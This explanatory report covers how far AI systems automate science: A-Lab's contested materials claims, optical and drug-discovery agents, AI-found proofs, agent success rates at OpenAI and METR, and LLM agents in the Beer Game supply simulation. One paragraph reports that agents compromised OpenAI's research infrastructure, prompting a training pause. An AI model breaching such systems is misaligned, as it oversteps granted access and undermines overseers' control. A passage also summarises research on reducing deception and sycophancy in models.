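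A small misfit shows that the proposed crystals could have produced the pattern, but other crystals might have produced it too. A model with more adjustable parameters will also usually fit better, whether or not it is right. So before claiming a new compound, a chemist also has to try fitting known compounds, alone and in mixtures, and show that they fit the pattern less well.

### Why chemists objected

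Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results online soon after they appeared. He told VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that some of the models were "completely different to the data". He and colleagues in London and Princeton then checked the compounds one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they looked most closely at the 36 compounds that each made up more than half of its sample, including two that A-Lab's staff had made by hand after the robots failed. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

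| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem is disorder. In a calculated crystal, each element has its own positions. In a real crystal, atoms of similar elements often occupy each other's positions at random. Leeman and colleagues argue that if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in being ordered, the discoverer has to prove that the order exists.

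Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that staff made by hand, shows how a chemist checks this. The ordered crystal would produce an X-ray peak near 21.1°, and the sample had none there. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in many proportions, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit changes almost in a straight line from 4.214 ångströms in the first to 4.1718 in the second. The sample measured 4.2031, so the share of nickel among its metal atoms was about

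(4.214 − 4.2031) ÷ (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

That is close to the quarter the formula implies, so the sample looks like an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind chemists have studied for many years.

X-rays can't always distinguish a new compound from a known one, because atoms scatter them according to their number of electrons. Indium has 49, tin 50 and antimony 51, so swapping one for another hardly changes the pattern. Five of A-Lab's compounds were lead antimony oxides containing one other metal, such as tin or indium. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

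Leeman and colleagues concluded that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds and that none of the materials was new. The only one of the 36 with no problem noted was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate that had required the most work from A-Lab's algorithm. Mineralogists published a description of a natural form of it in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. A-Lab may well have made this compound without its software or staff having any report that it existed.

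### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, responded on LinkedIn. Chemistry in Australia quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better, but adding that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a reasonable defence of publishing the machine's own analysis, but it does not support the word "novel" in the title, which readers would take as a claim about the materials.

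In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked that work. They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. The paper's title also changed, although the notice doesn't mention this.

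| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| End of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 | Same or closely related compositions reported for many |

The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The A-Lab team and Leeman's group also define success differently. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, even if chemists have known that version for forty years. By that definition, A-Lab can usually make a compound it has no recipe for, but all 36 successes could be materials that were already known.

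The correction doesn't rule out that at least one compound was new. For instance, the supplement still lists no earlier report of one target, KBaPrWO₆. But Leeman and colleagues judged the fit for that compound too poor to show what the sample contained, so someone would have to make it again and use other measurements to find out.

### Errors at machine speed

A closed loop improves whatever its software measures. If A-Lab's software wrongly reported that a sample was mostly the target material, the loop stopped and recorded a success. The mistake could also affect later experiments, because A-Lab used a database of the reactions it had observed to decide which recipes to skip.

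The supplement's list of the 88 reactions A-Lab learned and stored in that database includes a disputed one, in which potassium carbonate and manganese oxide combine to form KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues think the product was more likely one or more known potassium manganese oxides with a similar layered structure. If they are right, A-Lab would plan future recipes around a reaction that doesn't happen. A chemist could record the same mistake in a notebook, but A-Lab consulted its database automatically while running about 21 experiments a day.

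Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, A-Lab recorded exceptions in about 3.9% of its operations, usually mechanical failures such as a robot arm not picking up an object. A misidentified powder raises no exception, because every machine has worked as intended.

Selecting the best result can also turn small errors into large ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 mixtures that all have the same true yield, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The highest measurement will typically be about 32% above the average. Measuring that mixture again would expose the error, which is why the repeat tests by Ginkgo's staff mattered. Repetition doesn't help if the software makes the same mistake every time, so A-Lab could have rescanned its lead antimony oxides repeatedly and still misidentified them as new.

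Better software could catch known kinds of error. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that tests several hypotheses about what a powder contains. Other programs can warn before an experiment that a compound is likely to be disordered. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting metals and other elements together in an electric arc. Three were new compounds with a predicted structure, and ten were disordered. An existing model that uses only a compound's formula had put the chance of disorder above 50% for nine of those ten, and at 20% or less for the three new compounds.

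A-Lab could add a check like this to its loop, but the warning exists because chemists already knew that disorder was a problem. In Chemistry World, the chemist Susan Latturner says that until AI systems can handle mixed sites, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to work out what a laboratory has made. Even after that, a person may be needed to catch other kinds of mistakes that nobody has written a check for yet.

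### An effect found with light

In *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Qiushi Engine, a group of language-model agents at Zhejiang University in China. They connected the agents to a laser, a device that shapes the beam, a diffuser that scrambles it, and cameras. One agent's job was to criticise the others' evidence.

In an early trial, the agents successfully repeated a published experiment on focusing light through a scattering material, then considered claiming that the method could also reconstruct images. The critic judged the evidence too weak, so the system ran another experiment. The result was negative, and the system limited its conclusion accordingly. A-Lab's loop had no equivalent step. A critic of this kind may still miss the same errors as the other agents, especially if they all run on the same language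 model.

For the main study, people gave the system only a broad theme, optical computing for artificial intelligence. It worked for about 21 hours, made 3,242 calls to language models and developed four research directions. The one that led to the main result was to combine two beams carrying different inputs. If the light waves reaching a point on the camera are a and b, the camera records a brightness of

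|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 Re(a*b),

where a* is the complex conjugate of a. The last term depends on both inputs together. The system isolated it by shifting the phase of one beam through four values and comparing the four readings. Language models also compare inputs in pairs, in an operation called attention, so light might one day do part of that work.

The system then tested whether the optical signal could show if two inputs were the same or different. It could, which no weighted sum of the separate inputs can do. In a second test, with eight inputs, the signal carried three kinds of information about each pair, while two comparison methods each failed on one kind. These results are good evidence that the effect is real.

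Its novelty is less certain. The equation describes ordinary interference, which is textbook physics, and the paper cites a 2019 design for optical neural networks that multiplies signals at a light detector. Using a scattering material to perform many such multiplications at once may be new. Yang and colleagues call the mechanism previously unreported "to our knowledge", but don't describe any check by outside specialists. The tests didn't compare the method's speed or energy use with a chip's, so they can't show that it matters for computing.

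After the system had explored its four directions, the second was picked for further work. This was the most important choice in the study and also the least clear, because Yang and colleagues don't specify whether a person or software made it. If a person did, the system generated the idea but a person recognised its value.

### Drug candidates that people tested

Two AI systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse, have produced hypotheses that held up in laboratory tests. Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank ideas. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia and new targets for treating liver fibrosis. Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which damages eyesight.

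*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that collaborating laboratories confirmed Co-Scientist's hypotheses in vitro (outside a living body) and that follow-up tests supported the eye treatment. It also notes that people selected the problems and carried out all the physical experiments. Those people therefore made the final decision about which candidates to test, though they may often have followed the machine's ranking.

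Another celebrated result concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published. The mechanism was therefore not a new discovery, but it made a good test of the system, because the researchers already knew the answer and it wasn't in the literature. (The test would be weaker if earlier papers had contained strong hints.)

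Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was no verified case of an AI agent making a truly new discovery and confirming it experimentally by itself. Yang and colleagues had claimed a case of almost exactly this kind. Both could be correct, since a discovery can be real before anyone independent has verified it.

### When a person decided

The cases differ in when a person judged that a result was true, and when a person judged that it mattered.

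| Case | Judging that it was true | Judging that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Software during the run, with staff checking poor fits; outside chemists after publication | Staff, when they chose the targets |
| Qiushi Engine | Agents during the run; the researchers before publication | The researchers chose the theme; it is unclear who chose the direction to pursue |
| Co-Scientist | Scientists who tested the hypotheses | Scientists, when they chose the problem and what to test |
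| Robin | Researchers who tested the drug, with Robin analysing data | Researchers, when they chose the disease |

A-Lab's staff did little to judge whether a compound was important. They chose compounds that looked stable and had convenient ingredients, and the process included no check on whether anyone would want them. In the two drug projects, people had to believe in a candidate enough to spend time testing it. This slowed the work, but it also meant a weak idea could fail before anyone announced it.

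### Human mistakes and machine records

Optimists can reply that people make the same mistakes. Di Gianluca and colleagues, all experienced researchers, at first missed earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that many successful syntheses also turned out not to be new despite that label. So A-Lab's mistaken claims are partly due to databases that human chemists use too.

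Di Gianluca and colleagues found the missing papers by searching the literature more thoroughly. Language models are already good at searching literature, so this search may be one of the easier parts of verification to automate. Deciding whether a disordered crystal counts as a new material is harder, because chemists don't fully agree on what makes a material new.

Machines can also keep complete records. King expects AI scientists to make research more reproducible, but he warns that they could also "automate error", and he wants every result to come with a full account of its origin. A-Lab's records let the team return to the original X-ray data more than two years later and check every reported success.

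Leeman and colleagues, who were outside the project, had to work from graphs in the paper's supplement because the measurements had not been released as numbers. They used digitising software to convert the graphs back into numbers, but it had trouble detecting the green dots that marked the measurements. They instead reconstructed the data by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference, and they acknowledge that the result was of lower quality than the original data.

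Even with good records, checking the results took much longer than producing them. A-Lab needed 17 days for its experiments, and about 26 months passed between the paper and its correction. Much of that time probably went on argument and peer review rather than analysis. A laboratory running continuously at the same rate would have completed more than 16,000 experiments in the meantime.

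## Research that needs only computers

Mathematics and AI research need no furnaces, pipettes or robot arms. If physical work is the main obstacle to automated research, these fields should be the closest to running without people. Some of their results are also much easier to check than laboratory results. A-Lab's paper was corrected about 26 months after publication, whereas a computer can often verify a proof written in a formal language within minutes.

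### A proof that a computer can check

One of the biggest mathematical results of 2026 concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be met at once. The conditions are statements such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and each of the n variables is either true or false. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer algorithms need fewer steps, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the number of steps must still grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above zero.

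In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs. A program checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone still has to read the theorem to make sure the formal version means what was intended, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument.

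Ordinary written proofs are more vulnerable to errors than proofs checked in Lean. OpenAI released its large collection of AI-written mathematics on 6 October, and the next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and Lean would have rejected any proof that relied on the wrong sign.

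A system can also be useful without being reliable if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of a hundred. If it makes 1,000 attempts, it will almost certainly produce a correct proof, and a checker can identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to sort through 1,000 plausible proofs, about 990 of them wrong. Drug researchers are closer to that position, because their tests are slow and often give the wrong answer.

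A proof checker can't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. That didn't matter for 3-SAT, because many other results depended on the hypothesis and computer scientists already knew that refuting it would be important.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

AI research falls between mathematics and chemistry in how easily results can be checked. A researcher learns within seconds whether her code runs, but she may need days of expensive computing to learn whether a new training method produces a better model.

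OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on how much of this work machines do. For tasks that the company's researchers handed to coding agents, it estimates the share that the agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

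Estimated success rates also varied with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, explains how the company judged success. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures probably rest on a similar method. Leaving out uncertain tasks can make a large difference to the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the success rate among the clear cases is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

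The rise since March is also hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated. Suppose agents only monitored runs and wrote serving code, and got no better at either. The overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46% if monitoring grew from nothing to 39% of the tasks. This may have happened on a smaller scale, since OpenAI found that its researchers' use of agents for monitoring increased notably between January and August. But agents have also improved on fixed sets of tasks, so the change in delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

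In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so it would not meet the end-to-end standard.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", as The Rundown AI reports. The interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor,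 GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The agents already do a great deal of work between these decisions. In October, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Higher totals don't necessarily mean more research, because an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds to both.

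### Why a 27-hour task is not 27 hours alone

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a way that avoids the problem of changing tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the time people needed. One way to write such a curve is

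p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR's 2025 paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

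The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's.

A 50% chance of success is also far too low for most unattended work. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes. For 99%, the limit falls to about 16 minutes. (METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would need many more very short tasks.)

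Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The agent will complete all ten about once in 1,000 projects. If the results are easy to check, the agent can retry each failed task, but retrying doesn't always help. METR gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the ten tasks came at random from a similar set, the chance that none were tasks the agent always fails would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so a person would almost always have to step in.

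Ordinary research also seems harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest value. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas researchers' requests often depend on earlier conversations or on understanding a large, unfamiliar codebase.

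*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam extrapolates from other benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one from Google's. The internal horizons would therefore be about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison may understate what the agents can do, because some of the tasks that researchers delegate could be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of a project that an agent can complete unattended.

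### Improving a score and choosing a question

AI agents can do research well when they have a clear measure of success, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes how agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

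This is stronger evidence than a high score on a coding test, because the agents had to find methods that worked and were compared with specialists. But each failure came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try another. The agents did not have to decide that sycophancy was a problem or work out how to measure it, which are also parts of research.

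In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a different skill by asking models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that in a November 2026 rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

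The test is small. Someone tossing a coin would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time, so even the 60% score is fairly weak evidence of skill, especially as it was the best of several. The difference between 60% and 50% is also only about nine pairs, which is too few to show that the newer models are worse. What the rerun does suggest is that large improvements in coding have not produced similar improvements in choosing research. (The labels are themselves opinions about proposals, so a better test would wait and see which projects succeeded.)

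METR found similar weaknesses. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier, models were clearly below it.

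This pattern fits Fedus's explanation of why AI became good at programming early. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, needs a quick and reliable signal. Finding out whether a research direction was good may take a year, and even then people may disagree.

### Experiments without a bench

Experiments in AI research also take time and money, even though they need no robot arms. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and they have a limited number of computers.

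METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is sensitive to the method and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't properly check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

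Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress may require a much larger increase in research labour. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

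Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to

√(labour × computing power).

With computing power unchanged, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate for doubling the pace to about ten times the labour, because the easiest ideas get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. If these estimates are right, a tenfold gain in researchers' labour has only doubled the pace of progress, even in a field that needs no physical lab work.

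People can also stop this kind of research for reasons other than cost. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Although the computers could have kept running, the company shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It later restored the part it had shut down, with tighter restrictions.

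### What carries over to physical research

AI research is better suited to automation than most chemistry because its materials are already digital, its tests are fairly quick, and its researchers work in the companies that build the agents. Yet people still choose most of the questions and step in to keep many of the longer tasks from failing. So even perfect laboratory robots would probably not be enough to automate chemistry today, at least for projects in which someone has to decide what is worth studying.

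Many physical projects don't require much of that judgement once they have begun. The goal of Ginkgo's experiment was to reduce the cost per gram of protein, and Bannigan's drug formulations had to meet four targets. These projects resemble Anthropic's ten failures more than the proposals in *TASTE*, so the agents' success at Anthropic makes it more plausible that software could choose the experiments without help. People would still have to choose the targets carefully, because an agent told only to reduce cost per gram might find a protein mixture that nobody can use at a larger scale.

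Software results can't be used to estimate how much difficulty physical work adds. Software tasks don't involve jammed racks or spilled powders, and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months on computer tasks doesn't imply that a robot's success rate improves at any particular speed. METR also measures tasks by how long they take a person, which would be misleading in a laboratory. If a chemist spends one hour preparing a sample and 26 hours waiting for the furnace, the task takes 27 hours, but hardly any of that time reflects its difficulty.

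Mathematical results can be checked more reliably than chemical ones, and better robots alone won't change that. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by rules that don't depend on how plausible it looks, so a system can produce many bad proofs without adding false theorems to its records. A-Lab's software also judged results quickly, but it could accept a misidentified material and use the result to plan more experiments. Physical research will gain the same benefit only where its instruments can reject wrong answers cheaply and reliably.

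## Whether AI agents can run supply decisions, and how far firms let them

Researchers use the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, to test whether AI agents can order stock well when the costs arrive late or fall on other firms.

### One order a week

Four players run a beer supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each is one echelon of the chain. Every week, each player ships what it can to the player below and decides how much to order from the one above, while the factory decides how much to brew.

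Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, use a version of the beer game in which a case of beer in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case that a customer is waiting for costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two weeks to arrive after it ships. The players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Their shared goal is to minimize the chain's total cost.

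In the beer game, a supply-chain exercise, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week from then on. That change alone often causes chaos. When players run short, they order extra, forget how much beer is already on its way, and order extra again the next week. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) cites a 1989 experiment in which players took account of only about a third of the stock they had already ordered.

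### How a forecast amplifies an order

The bullwhip effect can also arise when every player follows a sensible rule. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues analyse a retailer that forecasts weekly demand by averaging demand over the last p weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including beer on the way, up to a target. Without safety stock, the target is the forecast multiplied by the lead time L, where an order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L.

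Suppose L is 2, p is 4, and customers have been buying 10 cases a week. The forecast is 10 and the target is 20. Then customers buy 14 cases in one week, which raises the forecast to 11 and the target to 22. The retailer orders 14 cases to replace what it sold and 2 more to reach the new target, so the wholesaler receives an order for 16. If the wholesaler and distributor follow the same rule, they order 19 and 23.5 cases, so 4 extra cases sold to customers lead to 13.5 extra cases ordered from the factory. When the busy week drops out of the retailer's average, the target falls back to 20 and the retailer orders only 8 cases.

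Chen and colleagues show that the variance of the retailer's orders, divided by the variance of customer demand, is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 4, this is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The formula assumes that each week's demand is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution. It also assumes that the retailer can return unwanted stock for free, because the rule sometimes produces a negative order.

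Simchi-Levi shows in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* that the bounds multiply when each echelon in a longer chain sees only the orders it receives. Three echelons with the same L and p give a variance ratio of at least 2.5³, or about 15.6, so the third echelon's orders swing at least about four times as widely as customer demand (the square root of 15.6). Without safety stock, the exact variance ratio in this example is about 24.

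If the retailer shares its forecast of customer demand with everyone, the lead times add up instead. The ratio at the third echelon is then 1 + 2(6)/4 + 2(6²)/4² = 8.5. Sharing information therefore reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't remove it.

Long lead times are especially damaging because L is squared. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) gives this as the main reason the effect is much stronger for semiconductors, which can take 12 weeks or more to arrive from a foundry, than for consumer goods. With L = 13 and p = 4, the bound is already 28.6 at a single echelon.

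A retailer that never changed its target would pass customer demand on exactly and cause no bullwhip effect. But if customers permanently doubled their purchases, its target would be too low. Good players therefore have to judge whether a change in orders will last.

### Agents against students

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a separate AI agent. They compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts, and ran each AI set-up 30 times. In the best set-up, the agents' average cost was 80% below that of the student teams.

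| Player, 20-week game | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 |
| Student teams, average | $3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 |
| GPT-5 mini with demand data and a budget cap | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the same help | $1,063 |
| Best student team | $696 |
| Best AI set-up | $652 |

The student average comes from 11 results, because Long and colleagues excluded one team that ran up a cost of $208,920. Even so, a few bad teams raise it a lot. The best AI set-up cost 62% less than the median team and only about 6% less than the best one. GPT-5 mini beat the average team without any help, but not the median team. (The paper's text credits the best result to a model called Qwen-3 4B, while its appendix lists the matching cost under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

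The older models Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. A firm's software could reject such orders, but a person or a system would still have to place valid ones.

More information didn't always help. When the agents saw current customer demand, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse. But in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when agents could see stock and backlogs at other stages of the supply chain, the variance of orders fell in all four set-ups, and for GPT-5 the average variance fell by more than half. The studies used different models and patterns of demand, so a firm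 would have to test its own agents to see which result applies.

### The same chain with different results

Costs varied widely from game to game, which an average over 30 games doesn't show. In a 25-week version, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst game cost $8,644, even though customers bought the same amounts and the agents had the same instructions in every game.

Long and colleagues call this problem agent bullwhip. It concerns how much the order for a given week differs between repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one game. In week 15, the retailer might order 7 to 9 cases across games, while the factory brews 5 cases in one game and 60 in another. The differences also grow over time, because an odd order in week 3 changes the stock an agent sees in week 6.

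The agents' own decisions can cause this without any change in demand. Long and colleagues divide the variance of an order q into two parts:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)],

where D is the sequence of customer purchases. The first part comes from customers. The second part is what remains when the customers' purchases are fixed, so it comes from the agents. To isolate it, Long and colleagues ran games in which customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still varied, most of all upstream.

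A simplified model shows how small errors grow. Suppose each agent follows an order-up-to rule but adds a random error with variance σ² to its target each week. The part of the variance caused by the agents at echelon k is then at least

2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight of the latest week in the forecast. The factor of 2 appears because a target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and removes one from the next. If σ² is 1, θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, then Γ is 2.6. The bound is 2 for the retailer and about 56 for the factory.

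Long and colleagues asked the models for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. For example, the models overreact to backlogs or ignore beer that is already on the way, and asking again repeats the mistake.

That can't be the full explanation, because a model that always made the same mistake would play every game the same way. The votes must sometimes be close. If 51 answers are for 8 cases and 49 are for 20, another hundred answers could easily reverse the result, and the supply chain would then amplify the difference.

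### Capping the orders or retraining the model

One effective remedy, used by Long and colleagues, was to cap each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped it from ordering huge amounts when it ran short. In the 20-week game, the cap reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But a real firm doesn't know its total future demand, so it would have to estimate the limit. If the limit were too low, the agent couldn't respond to a lasting increase in demand.

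The other remedy was reinforcement learning. The training program ran groups of simulated games and raised the probability of the decisions that led to lower costs. The training games used random demand, while the test used the standard jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
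| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with a budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained as one shared model | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The trained model's worst game cost less than the best 25-week student result, which was $1,582.50. This is much stronger evidence that agents can beat students at this game than the 80% figure, because it doesn't depend on the weakest teams.

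Long and colleagues describe this method as learning from system-wide rewards, but their main results come from a version that rewarded each agent for its own later costs. That version was the best of the four they tried. All four agents shared one model, which learnt from the experience of every echelon. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each echelon on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. The benefit may therefore come more from pooling experience than from rewarding agents for the good of the chain. Pooling would be difficult in practice, since a retailer and its suppliers are usually different companies and may not want to share their costs.

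### A typhoon warning

Students are a weak benchmark for a firm that already has ordering software. Joo and colleagues compared newer models with an ordinary order-up-to rule. The supply chain in their study has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the last two. Each company orders once a day, and customers buy an average of 4 units a day.

On day 11, every company receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so only those placed by day 12 can arrive before it.

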